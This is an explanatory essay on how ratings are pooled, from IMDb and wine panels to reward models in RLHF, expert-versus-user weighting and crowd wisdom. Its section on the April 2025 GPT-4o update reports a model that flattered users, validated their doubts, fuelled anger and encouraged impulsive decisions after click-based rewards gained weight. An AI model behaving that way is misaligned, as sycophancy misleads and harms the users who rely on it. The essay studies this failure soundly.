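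*How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, by Follows, analysed 85 million votes on 73,000 films. IMDb's official rating was below the plain mean for almost four films in five. One exception was *The Goat Life*, with a mean of 5.7 and an official rating of 7.1. Follows suspects that most films receive some 10s from their own cast and crew, which would explain why IMDb's formula usually lowers scores.

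This kind of weighting can make a score jump. Another forum user, filmcritic, reported that a rating fell from 6.9 to 5.4 when the number of votes rose from 115 to 116. In a plain mean, one extra vote could have lowered it by at most about 0.05, so the formula presumably began treating some earlier votes differently.

A robust rule doesn't help much when most of the votes are hostile. Follows reports that 93.7% of 88,000 votes for the series *Queen Cleopatra* were 1s, which its director attributes to a racist campaign. The median and any ordinary trimmed mean would also be 1. IMDb told the director that the rating was correct. To get a different score, IMDb would have to exclude some votes, and it would need something other than an averaging rule to decide which ones.

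### Wine panels and the Borda count

In a wine panel, the judges who use the widest range of scores have the most influence on the mean. Suppose one judge gives wine X 88 and wine Y 86, a second gives them 87 and 85, and a third gives them 70 and 95. Y wins on the mean, by 88.7 to 81.7, even though two of the three judges prefer X. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine sets medal thresholds at 80, 85 and 90, so with these means Y would get a silver and X a bronze.

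Organisers can reduce this effect by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores and dividing by the judge's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes strictness, as the correction for film ratings did, and dividing gives every judge the same spread. But dividing also discards real differences in how strongly judges feel. A judge who scores three wines 6, 6 and 7 gets the same standardised scores as one who gives them 1, 1 and 10.

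Another option is to ignore the size of the gaps between scores and use only each judge's ranking of the wines. Bodington reports that in a set of 8,400 competition scores, unusually many fell just below the medal thresholds, which suggests that some judges chose a medal first and then a number to match. The gap between an 84 and an 85 may therefore mean something quite different from the gap between an 86 and an 87.

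The Borda count gives each item points based on how each judge ranks it, then adds up the points. With three items, a judge's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets none. With just wines X and Y, each judge's favourite gets 1 point, and X wins by 2 to 1.

Unlike the rules in the table of films, the Borda count depends on who gave which rating. Suppose the six people who gave R a 7 all gave Q a 9. The other four all gave R a 2, and one of them gave Q a 9 while three gave it a 4. Q gets 17 points, P gets 7 and R gets 6, so P finishes above R even though six of the ten people prefer R to P. If each film had the same ten ratings but only three of the people who gave R a 7 had given Q a 9, R would get 9 points and P would still get 7.

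One rater can change an item's total by at most 2 points out of 20, however strongly they feel. The Borda count's weakness is that the order of two items can depend on which other items are on the list.

### What a reward model does with pooled comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons follows the Borda count. Their result concerns hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the model's training data, such as whether the rater is an expert, what instructions they had, or how much money they have.

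The proof assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, have unlimited data, and use a reward model that can give any answer any score. When the model fits the data as well as possible, it predicts as many wins for each answer as the answer actually had. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every other answer, so the answers with the most wins must have the highest rewards. An answer's total wins against all the others equal its Borda points.

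Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, A averages 1.2 points (0.6 × 2), B averages 1.4 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) and C averages 0.4. B wins although 60% of raters prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

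The formula from the first section gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, and A a reward 1.24 higher than C's. The model's predictions differ from what the raters chose:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The percentages in each row differ between the two columns, but each answer's total is the same in both. A's two percentages, for example, add up to 120. No set of three rewards can reproduce all three choices, because a model that gives A a higher reward than B must also predict that A beats C by more than B does. The model's rewards are a compromise that gets the first comparison wrong.

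Without C, the developer would have had only the first comparison, and A would have won with a reward 0.41 higher than B's. The winner also depends on how often each pair comes up. A and B tie if raters see that pair exactly twice as often as each of the others, and A wins if they see it more often than that. Developers therefore influence the result when they choose which answers to compare, even if they never change a verdict.

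B may be the right answer, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% put A last. If the majority value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, B's average value is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. But if the majority value B at only 0.1, and the minority value C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, with the other values unchanged, A's average is 0.92 and B's is 0.46. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, however many the developer collects.

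Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which the reward model ranks answers correctly: roughly, hidden differences between raters must affect every answer in the same way. Random error may often meet this condition, but lasting differences between groups often won't. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly, but a comparison can't record how badly, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, though they warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme views.

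Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. But the Borda count is not guaranteed to follow the majority on each pair.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to contradict this. If only one person judges each pair, RLHF does follow the majority. But the majority on each pair is then just that one person, and another rater might have chosen differently, so we can infer little from the result about what most people want.

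Most real datasets also differ from the theory in having only two answers to each prompt, so there is no C to compare with A and B. But reward models apply what they learn from one prompt to others, so something similar could happen with styles of answer. A cautious style might earn a high reward mostly by beating careless answers, even if most people prefer a more direct style when they see the two together. Developers could check for this by comparing the reward model's predictions with raters' choices for each pair of styles.

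Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, supporters of A could say they prefer C to B. If slightly more than a third of them did this, B would lose enough points for A to win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues that takes the median of several fitted models instead of fitting one model to all the data. This defence gives raters much less reason to lie, but a median can still change abruptly when raters form two nearly equal camps.

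Siththaranjan and colleagues instead had the model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which standard the raters had used. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In effect, this rule gives more weight to whichever standard gives an answer its lowest score, which is sensible when one of the standards is safety. For matters of taste, it would favour answers that nobody minds over ones that many people love but some dislike.

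### How far the result can be from the best one

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value a method can lose by relying on comparisons. They assumed that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and usually chooses whichever of two answers they value more. A number called β measures how reliable these choices are. At a β of 4.6, someone choosing between the worst and best possible answers would pick the worst 1% of the time.

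A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half of what was possible. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^-β)/(1 - e^-β)

At a β of 4.6, this is 2.34. An invented example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and the others at 0, and everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose their favourite, but the majority choose against it only 61% of the time because they hardly care. The favourite therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average value is 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of the others, but the data don't distinguish it from them.

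Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative beats on average, and it does so without giving each answer a reward. In the example with A, B and C, that answer is A, which beats both of the others by 60% to 40%. The method uses a mixture when preferences form a cycle, for instance when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

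Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count, and so of standard RLHF, is at most the square of that formula, or 5.5 at a β of 4.6. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this limit to twice the formula, or 4.7. The improvement is greater when people choose more reliably. At a β of 10, the limit falls from about 25 to about 10.

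Alipour and Goyal proved the same limit for Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats and ignores the margins. Choosing the answer that the most people rank first is much worse. With 100 answers and a β of 4.6, its distortion can be nearly 50, because many similar good answers can split the vote and let a bad one win. A developer who asks raters only for their favourite from a long list therefore discards a lot of useful information.

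These limits for RLHF assume that the model can give whichever answer has the highest reward. In practice, developers keep it close to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c. Fitting those comparisons well makes the reward model rank a and b in the wrong order. Because the starting model almost never gives c, the trained model is left with a and b, and it favors the worse one. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

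The example only works if raters see very different answers from those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match, which is the case that matters to developers who have people compare the starting model's own answers. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the chance of seeing one answer depends on which other answer appears beside it. This could affect the public leaderboard Arena, which ranks models with the same formula and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The proof concerns the worst possible data, so it doesn't show that Arena's rankings are bad.

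All of these results concern the average person, so a method could meet its guarantee and still serve a small group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that meets the guarantee of Nash learning for several overlapping groups at once. The method needs each person's group memberships as input, and it can give different people different answers.

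They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person in the training data. In whichever of six groups fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Learning what the whole population liked therefore gave the worst-served group a worse result than random choice. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, which may have made the difference look larger. Even so, 1.28 is well below the theoretical worst cases. A developer with ratings from both experts and users could measure distortion in their own data in the same way.

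### When pay depends on the score

Pay in the games industry has sometimes depended on an aggregate score. Greenwood-Ericksen and colleagues describe the best-known case, *Fallout: New Vegas*, developed by Obsidian Entertainment for the publisher Bethesda. Obsidian reportedly received a fixed payment and would have earned a bonus if the game had reached its Metascore target of 85, but it scored 84. The original source, a tweet by Obsidian developer Chris Avellone, has since disappeared.

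With a target like this, small details of the aggregation rule matter. Suppose a game has 40 equally weighted reviews with an average of 84.4, which rounds to 84. If one critic had given it an A- instead of a B+, Metacritic would have recorded 91 instead of 83, and the average would have risen to 84.6, which rounds to 85. The critic may not have known that money depended on the difference, and the studio couldn't have checked the actual calculation because Metacritic keeps its weights secret.

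Publishers had some reason to care about the score. Greenwood-Ericksen and colleagues compared the Metascores and sales of 196 console games and found a correlation of 0.55, or 0.72 after taking logarithms of both. They conclude that Metacritic is a valuable tool despite its flaws, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show that higher scores cause higher sales. Good games may both score well and sell well, and heavy marketing could also play a part. Even if the score predicts sales well, it may stop doing so once studios start working to raise it.

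Some studios worked to raise their games' Metascores. Creative Assembly estimated how much individual features would add to a game's Metascore, in steps as small as half a percentage point. In at least four documented cases, studio employees posted user reviews of games they had worked on without disclosing their involvement. Those reviews couldn't have changed the Metascore, but they could have changed the user score beside it. Posting such reviews only changes a score, whereas estimating the effect of a feature may well lead to better games if critics like what players like.

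Each rule rewards different improvements. A studio paid by its share of positive reviews gains nothing by turning a 6 into a 9, so it has an incentive to make films like P. A studio paid by the median would earn no less if the four people who gave R a 2 liked it even less. A studio paid by the mean could offset four unhappy people by delighting a few others.

AI training rewards a model in a similar way. A model trained to get approval clicks gains nothing by making an acceptable answer excellent. A model trained on pooled comparisons gains by giving answers that beat many alternatives, including poor ones it would never have given. B won because it always beat C, and adding more answers like C would increase B's lead. Developers can reduce this effect by having raters compare answers the model is likely to give, and by collecting new comparisons as those answers change during training.

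## Deciding how much each group should count

When a developer pools expert and user judgments, each group's influence depends on how many judgments it supplies. The developer therefore sets the weights when it recruits the two groups, even if nobody discusses the weights.

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 90% of experts prefer answer B. The pooled result, and the gap that a standard reward model would fit to it, depend on the mix:

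| Experts' share of verdicts | Verdicts for A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | -0.62 |
| 100% | 10% | -2.20 |

The tie comes at 20% experts rather than 50% because the experts are closer to unanimous than the users are.

Budgets often determine the mix. If an expert's verdict costs ten times as much as a user's and the developer spends the same amount on each group, experts supply one verdict in 11, and A wins. If the developer collects two verdicts from each group on every comparison, as in MultiPref, experts supply half and B wins. The mix can also vary within a dataset. Experts might supply 20% of all verdicts but nearly all of those on medicine and almost none on poetry.

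Weights can change the winner only where most experts and most users prefer different answers. In those cases, the developer can work out where the tie falls:

Experts' share at a tie = (u - 1/2)/(u - e)

Here u and e are the shares of users and experts who prefer A, so the example gives 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If the developer thinks any expert weight between 30% and 70% would be reasonable, B wins throughout that range and the developer doesn't need to choose an exact weight. If the tie falls inside the range, someone should look at why the groups disagree. Two verdicts per group are too few for this calculation, so it works better for a type of answer than for a single comparison.

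Developers can also change the weights after collecting the data, but this makes the result less precise. If experts supplied 100 of 1,000 verdicts and the developer wants them to have half the influence, each expert verdict must count nine times as much as a user's. The result is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted verdicts, because half the weight rests on 100 verdicts.

### The weights that minimise error

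If the goal is to estimate one quantity, such as an answer's accuracy, the best weights depend on each group's bias and variance. Bias is how far a group's average would be from the truth even with unlimited raters. Variance is how much that average varies by chance, and it shrinks as the group grows.

Suppose the experts are unbiased, but there are so few of them that their average has a variance of 1.0. The users are numerous, so their average has a variance of only 0.05, but they have a bias of 0.5. If the experts get a weight of w, the users get 1 - w, and the groups' random errors are independent:

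Expected squared error = w² × 1.0 + (1 - w)² × (0.5² + 0.05)

The last bracket is the users' own expected squared error, 0.30. The total is smallest when the experts' weight equals the users' error divided by the sum of the two groups' errors:

Best expert weight = 0.30/(1.0 + 0.30) = 0.23

The expected squared error is then also 0.23, compared with 0.30 for users alone and 1.0 for experts alone. The users get more than three quarters of the weight even though they are biased and the experts aren't. Splitting the weight equally would give an error of 0.33, which is worse than ignoring the experts.

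With ten times as many equally skilled experts, the variance of their average falls to 0.1, their best weight rises to 0.75, and the error falls to 0.075. Ten times as many users would reduce the error only from 0.23 to 0.20, because most of the users' error is bias.

The weight of 0.23 is for a developer who knows roughly how large the users' bias is but not which way it goes on a particular answer. A developer who knew both could subtract the bias from the users' average, which would reduce the error to about 0.05 and leave hardly any weight on the experts.

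A bias that raises every score equally doesn't affect comparisons, for the same reason that strictness doesn't. Biases that favour some answers over others, such as a liking for confident or flattering ones, do cause harm.

The calculation also assumes that the experts are unbiased. If both groups overrate long answers, no set of weights will remove that bias. If one group overrates them and the other underrates them, a mixture may be better than either group alone, even with unlimited raters.

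### Finding out how large the bias is

Developers rarely know a group's bias, because the ratings alone don't reveal it. If experts give an answer 6 on average and users give it 6.5, either group could be off by half a point, or both could be wrong.

Developers can estimate the bias by comparing both groups' ratings with an outside check, such as a reference work for medical claims or the success rate of people who followed the instructions. The check should cover the same kinds of answers as the dataset, because users may be much better at judging the claims that are easiest to verify.

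The estimate of the bias doesn't have to be very precise. Suppose the difference between the users' average and the checked value has a standard deviation of 1 across answers. If the true bias is 0.5, an estimate from a hundred checked answers would usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Estimates in that range would give the experts a weight between 0.12 and 0.35, and the expected squared error would be at most 0.25, close to the best possible 0.23. But a developer who guessed that the bias was 1.0 would give the experts a weight of 0.51, and the error would be 0.33.

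A check that both sides would accept is harder to find in matters of taste. Roberto Asmat, Karol Borowiecki and Marc Law looked for one in classical music. They studied 370 competitions in which both a jury and the audience awarded prizes, according to WU Vienna's *Crowd wisdom* (2024). The two picked the same winner only 38% of the time. Juries, unlike audiences, tended to mark down women and musicians from the host country.

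Asmat and colleagues then found that winners of the audience prize were more likely to win other competitions later, but winners of the jury prize were not. Asmat thinks this justifies calling the juries biased. This is decent evidence, but later prizes are an imperfect measure of quality. A musician who has won a major jury prize may have less reason to keep entering competitions, which would make the juries look worse at spotting talent than they are.

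### When a few good judges beat a crowd

Averaging people's judgments can remove much of the advantage individual experts have. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics, students and Mechanical Turk workers to predict how people would perform in an experiment under different incentives. On average, an academic's prediction was off by 169 points, an undergraduate's by 187 and a Mechanical Turk worker's by 271. But the average of five undergraduates' predictions was off by only 115, compared with 114 for five academics. With 20 people in each group, the undergraduates were slightly more accurate, at 95 against 99.

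A crowd can't catch up this way if its members share a large bias. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. In a second experiment, a different group first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer after each one.

Fiechter and Kornell measured squared errors as a proportion of the true number, and estimated how much of the error would disappear if they averaged more people:

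| | Error that averaging removes | Error that remains | Total for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| After practice | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.027 |

One person with practice was therefore more accurate than an unlimited number of people without it (0.027 against 0.045). A few minutes of feedback removed most of the shared bias. Developers may be able to do something similar by training crowdworkers on answers with known errors, which would be much cheaper than hiring people with degrees. However, counting asterisks is far simpler than checking a legal argument.

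After practice, each person's guesses hardly varied, so averaging them no longer helped, though averaging different people's guesses still did. A developer with money for more expert verdicts should therefore usually buy them from additional experts, except for the repeat verdicts needed to check reliability.

Another approach is to choose people by their past accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick used decades of forecasts of inflation, unemployment and other indicators to rank professional economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. Duke's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the average forecast of the top 10 was more accurate than that of the whole panel, and that adding more economists made it less accurate. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri likewise found in *The Wisdom of Smaller,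 Smarter Crowds* that small groups of skilled fantasy football players, chosen in advance, did better than the full crowd.

All of the economists were experts by profession, so the label "expert" would not have identified the best 10. Developers would need each rater's record on questions with known answers, and if those records were short, they could easily pick people who had merely been lucky. Huang, Broomell and Golman point out in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that weights based on poor estimates of past performance can make the result worse than a simple average. The published version, *A hypothesis test algorithm* (2024), proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to use weights.

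### Crowds in matters of taste

The questions about asterisks and the economy had right answers. Other people's opinions are less obviously useful for predicting what someone will enjoy. *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments, which IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes. In one, 108 people rated pieces of music from many genres. In the other, people watched clips from short films and forecast how much they would enjoy the whole films. A week later, they watched and rated the films.

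In both experiments, a simple average of the other participants' judgments was a good guide to what a person would like. The researchers suggest that 10 to 15 opinions can be enough if they come from people whose tastes are similar to the person's but not all the same. Almost any outside opinion helps someone who knows little about an item, while someone who knows it well does better with opinions from people who share their tastes.

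Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, examined this trade-off with the ratings of 14,000 people who had rated the same 100 jokes. They divided the people into communities of 250 and hid each person's ratings of 25 jokes. They then used the other members' ratings to predict which joke in each hidden pair the person had found funnier.

Analytis and colleagues compared ways of predicting a person's taste in jokes from other people's ratings. Copying a random member of the community gave the right answer about 54% of the time. When the person had rated only a few jokes, averaging the community's ratings was among the best methods. Methods that gave more weight to people with similar ratings did better only once the person had rated about 15 jokes. With fewer ratings, the people who seemed most similar had often agreed by chance.

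The crowd's average rating predicted more than 70% of the choices of people with mainstream tastes. It did worse than chance for people with unusual tastes, who more often than not preferred the joke the crowd liked less. All of these people were willing to rate 100 jokes, so they may not be typical.

A single reward model has the same weakness, and more ratings from the same population won't fix it. Giving experts more weight would help users with unusual tastes only if those users' tastes were closer to the experts'. A developer shouldn't assume they are, and would need some users to rate the same answers as the experts to find out.

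### What different raters do to a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters affects a trained model, though they compared demographic groups rather than experts and users. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group.

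Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional awareness scores about 5 points higher than training on conservatives'. Training on White participants' ratings raised those scores by about the same amount compared with training on Black participants'.

These figures come from comparing datasets that come entirely from one group or the other. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 40% to 60% would lower toxicity by only about 0.7 points. The effect could be larger for groups that disagree more, as trained writers and general readers do about prose.

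The results don't show that one group's ratings produced better models. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, to score the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to some participants' than to others'. How strictly each group rated could also explain part of the difference. Men rated the original answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals and White participants did, respectively.

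How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement had a larger effect than which group they chose. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, training on the majority verdict by 16, and training only on answers where all raters agreed by 4. A majority verdict gives the minority on each item no weight. The unanimous answers made a much smaller dataset, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. But averaging the ratings left one label per answer, as the majority verdict did, and still reduced toxicity by 23 points, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain why the majority verdict did worse than the individual ratings.

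### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' immediate reactions too much influence when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

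The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who are experienced model designers, said the model felt slightly off. But they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported that it was sycophantic. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It decided to trust the users' reactions and completed the release on April 25.

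The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

A small change in weights can have a large effect on a trained model. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the main signal but loses by 0.5 on users' clicks. With 35% of the weight on clicks and the rest on the main signal, the candid answer has the higher total. With 40% on clicks, the flattering answer does, and training makes the model more likely to flatter. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much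 of the problem came from the clicks.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, a model trained on those clicks will also do well in a test that counts them. There were only a few testers and their complaints were vague, but their judgments didn't depend on whether the model had pleased them in a single conversation. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), similarly said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

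The episode is weaker evidence that experts should generally outvote users. The testers didn't identify the main problem, and users helped expose it within days. Users' clicks conflicted with their later complaints, so what users seemed to want depended on when and how OpenAI asked.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. That amounts to a veto rather than a larger weight. If testers' opinions instead made up 5% of an overall score, enough happy users could always outweigh them. A veto is sensible for serious defects, but if testers could also veto a tone they disliked, users would have no say in style.

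### When developers overrule users

OpenAI made something closer to the opposite mistake a few months later. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users were distraught, and Fortune (2025) quotes one who compared the change to losing "a piece of stability, solace, and love". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, to the new model. In a fuller quotation in ITPro, OpenAI said these users had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

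OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when only 0.1% of its hundreds of millions of users, or several hundred thousand people, still chose it. OpenAI hasn't said that experts' opinions led it to first remove the model, so the episode is clearer evidence that the company misjudged what users valued than that experts imposed their taste. It also doesn't show that users were right to want the old model back, since some of the warmth they missed may have been the flattery OpenAI was trying to reduce.

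The music juries are a clearer case of experts and the public wanting different things. Trained writers and general readers also had opposite preferences when AI models had only instructions to work from. A developer who used only the writers' verdicts would have trained a model to avoid prose that most readers preferred.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the experts noticed. If they saw a serious error, their judgment should prevail, but if they just disliked the style, users get a product they like less and gain nothing. Testing the trained model on users can show whether this has happened. OpenAI says in its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, that the changes to tone and conversational flow came directly from user feedback, and that benchmarks don't always reveal problems of this kind.

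### Accuracy and representation

The weights in the bias and variance calculation depend on which group's average is likely to be closest to the truth. They change with the number of raters, so the experts' weight rose from 0.23 to 0.75 when there were more experts. This is appropriate for estimating a fact but not for an election, where a region shouldn't gain influence because officials counted its votes more carefully.

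Weights based on representation reflect whom the system serves or affects. If 20% of users are over 65, their judgments get 20% of the weight, regardless of how many of them took part or how consistent their ratings were. If those ratings are noisy, the developer should collect more of them rather than reduce the group's weight.

The two approaches often give the same result when the aim is to estimate average opinion, as in a poll, but not always. Suppose 10% of users belong to a group that would rate an answer 10 points higher, out of 100, than everyone else. The developer has plenty of ratings from the others but only four from this group, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Giving the group a 10% weight adds about 1.6 to the expected squared error of the overall average. Leaving it out shifts the average by 1 point, which adds only 1.0. Dropping the group therefore gives the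 lower expected error, but a developer who had promised every user a say could not do it.

Representation also can't justify giving experts much influence. If one user in 200 is a pharmacist, representation would give pharmacists 0.5% of the weight. A developer who gives them half needs a different reason. The pharmacists may know more about the question, which an outside check can support, or the company may want them to apply its own policy, as in Coyne's extension model.

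Developers who choose representation still have to decide whom to represent. Weighting users by how often they use the product gives the heaviest users the most influence, while weighting each person equally gives occasional users more. Neither method counts people who never use the product but could be harmed by its answers. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings from Black and White participants, which was right for comparing the groups. Using the same proportions to train a public chatbot would mean deciding that the groups should have equal influence regardless of their size.

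Routine quality control can also undo these choices. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of a representative panel, and 30% of them fail a consistency test, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the developer removes everyone who fails, the older group's share falls to about 16%. The developer can restore it to 20% by giving the remaining older raters more weight, but should first check whether those who failed had different opinions from those who passed. If they did, the remaining raters won't represent the group's opinions, even with the extra weight.

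## When to keep the groups' judgments separate

When tastes differ, even the best aggregation rule leaves some people with an answer they would gladly swap. Suppose 60 people value answer A at 8 out of 10 and answer B at 5, while another 40 value A at 3 and B at 9:

| What people receive | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Everyone gets B | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |
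| Each group gets its favourite | 8 | 9 | 8.4 |

A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher mean score. Even so, giving everyone B scores 1.8 points lower than giving each group its favourite. No set of weights can close that gap, because weights only determine which single answer everyone gets.

The groups' disagreement is a problem here only because no single answer suits both. If both groups valued a third answer at 8, giving it to everyone would yield an average of 8.0, and separate answers would add just 0.4.

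### An experiment with two quizzes

In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested the effect of pooled ratings in a preregistered experiment. Participants from Prolific, all under 30 or over 50, chose between two quizzes about celebrities and a dull task, counting zeros. Counting zeros paid a guaranteed £2.50. A quiz paid £0.80 plus £0.45 for each right answer out of ten, and people who took one could then rate it from 1 to 5 stars.

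In some versions, one quiz was easier for everyone, while in others, one quiz suited younger people and the other suited older people. In a pretest, older people earned an average of £4.00 on the quiz suited to their age group and £2.38 on the other, while younger people earned £3.89 and £2.46. The quizzes had neutral names, Blue and Yellow, so participants had little information about them except the ratings.

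For each version with ratings, the researchers ran 14 sequences of 30 people, half from each age group, in random order. Each person saw the ratings that earlier people in the same sequence had left. The main analysis compared the last 15 people in each sequence, who saw the most ratings, with people who saw no ratings.

When one quiz was easier for everyone, ratings raised average earnings by £0.43, or 14%. Among people who took a quiz, the share choosing the better one rose from 32% to 73%. When different quizzes suited different age groups, average earnings hardly changed, with a statistically insignificant fall of £0.04. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about £0.29 or more, so a small gain or loss is still possible.

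Pooled ratings affected who earned the money. For each star by which the younger people's quiz was rated above the other, younger participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned £0.19 less, but that could easily be chance. There is therefore better evidence that ratings helped one group relative to the other than that they harmed anyone. This analysis was not preregistered.

Which quiz got ahead depended partly on who arrived first. Sequences with more young people in the first half tended to favour the young people's quiz in the second half. Similarly, a chatbot trained on feedback from its first users could keep reflecting their tastes.

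Bohren and colleagues then tried three remedies. When participants saw separate ratings from each age group, the last 15 people in each sequence earned 13% more than with pooled ratings. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had at least five didn't help, because the first quiz to reach five then had the advantage. Replacing ratings with a personal recommendation from an algorithm raised earnings about as much as separate ratings did.

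The algorithm sent more people to the right quiz than separate ratings did, but those people earned about £0.40 less on it. One possible reason is that the algorithm was trained only on data from people who chose to take a quiz, so it couldn't identify who would be better off counting zeros. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

Conditions were unusually good for separating the ratings because the researchers built the quizzes around age, left out everyone between 30 and 50, and got ratings from 97% of the people who took a quiz. The labels "expert" and "user" divide people's tastes much less neatly.

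### Separate records, separate scores and separate answers

A developer can record which group gave each verdict without giving the groups different answers. Keeping this record takes little effort, and the developer can still pool the verdicts later. Giving people different answers makes sense only if the raters belong to the groups that will receive them. A pharmacist who checks a dose is there to catch errors, and nobody should offer patients a dose because patients liked it best. But doctors and patients who use the same chatbot are two audiences, and they may reasonably want different answers to the same question.

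The simplest way to use such records is to publish two scores, as Rotten Tomatoes does. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then look at the doctors' score, the patients' score or both. With many groups, a developer can report the average and the lowest score, as *APPA* (2026) does. *APPA* averages each group's score over all the test questions before comparing groups, so a group could have a high score despite getting poor answers to the few questions it cares about most.

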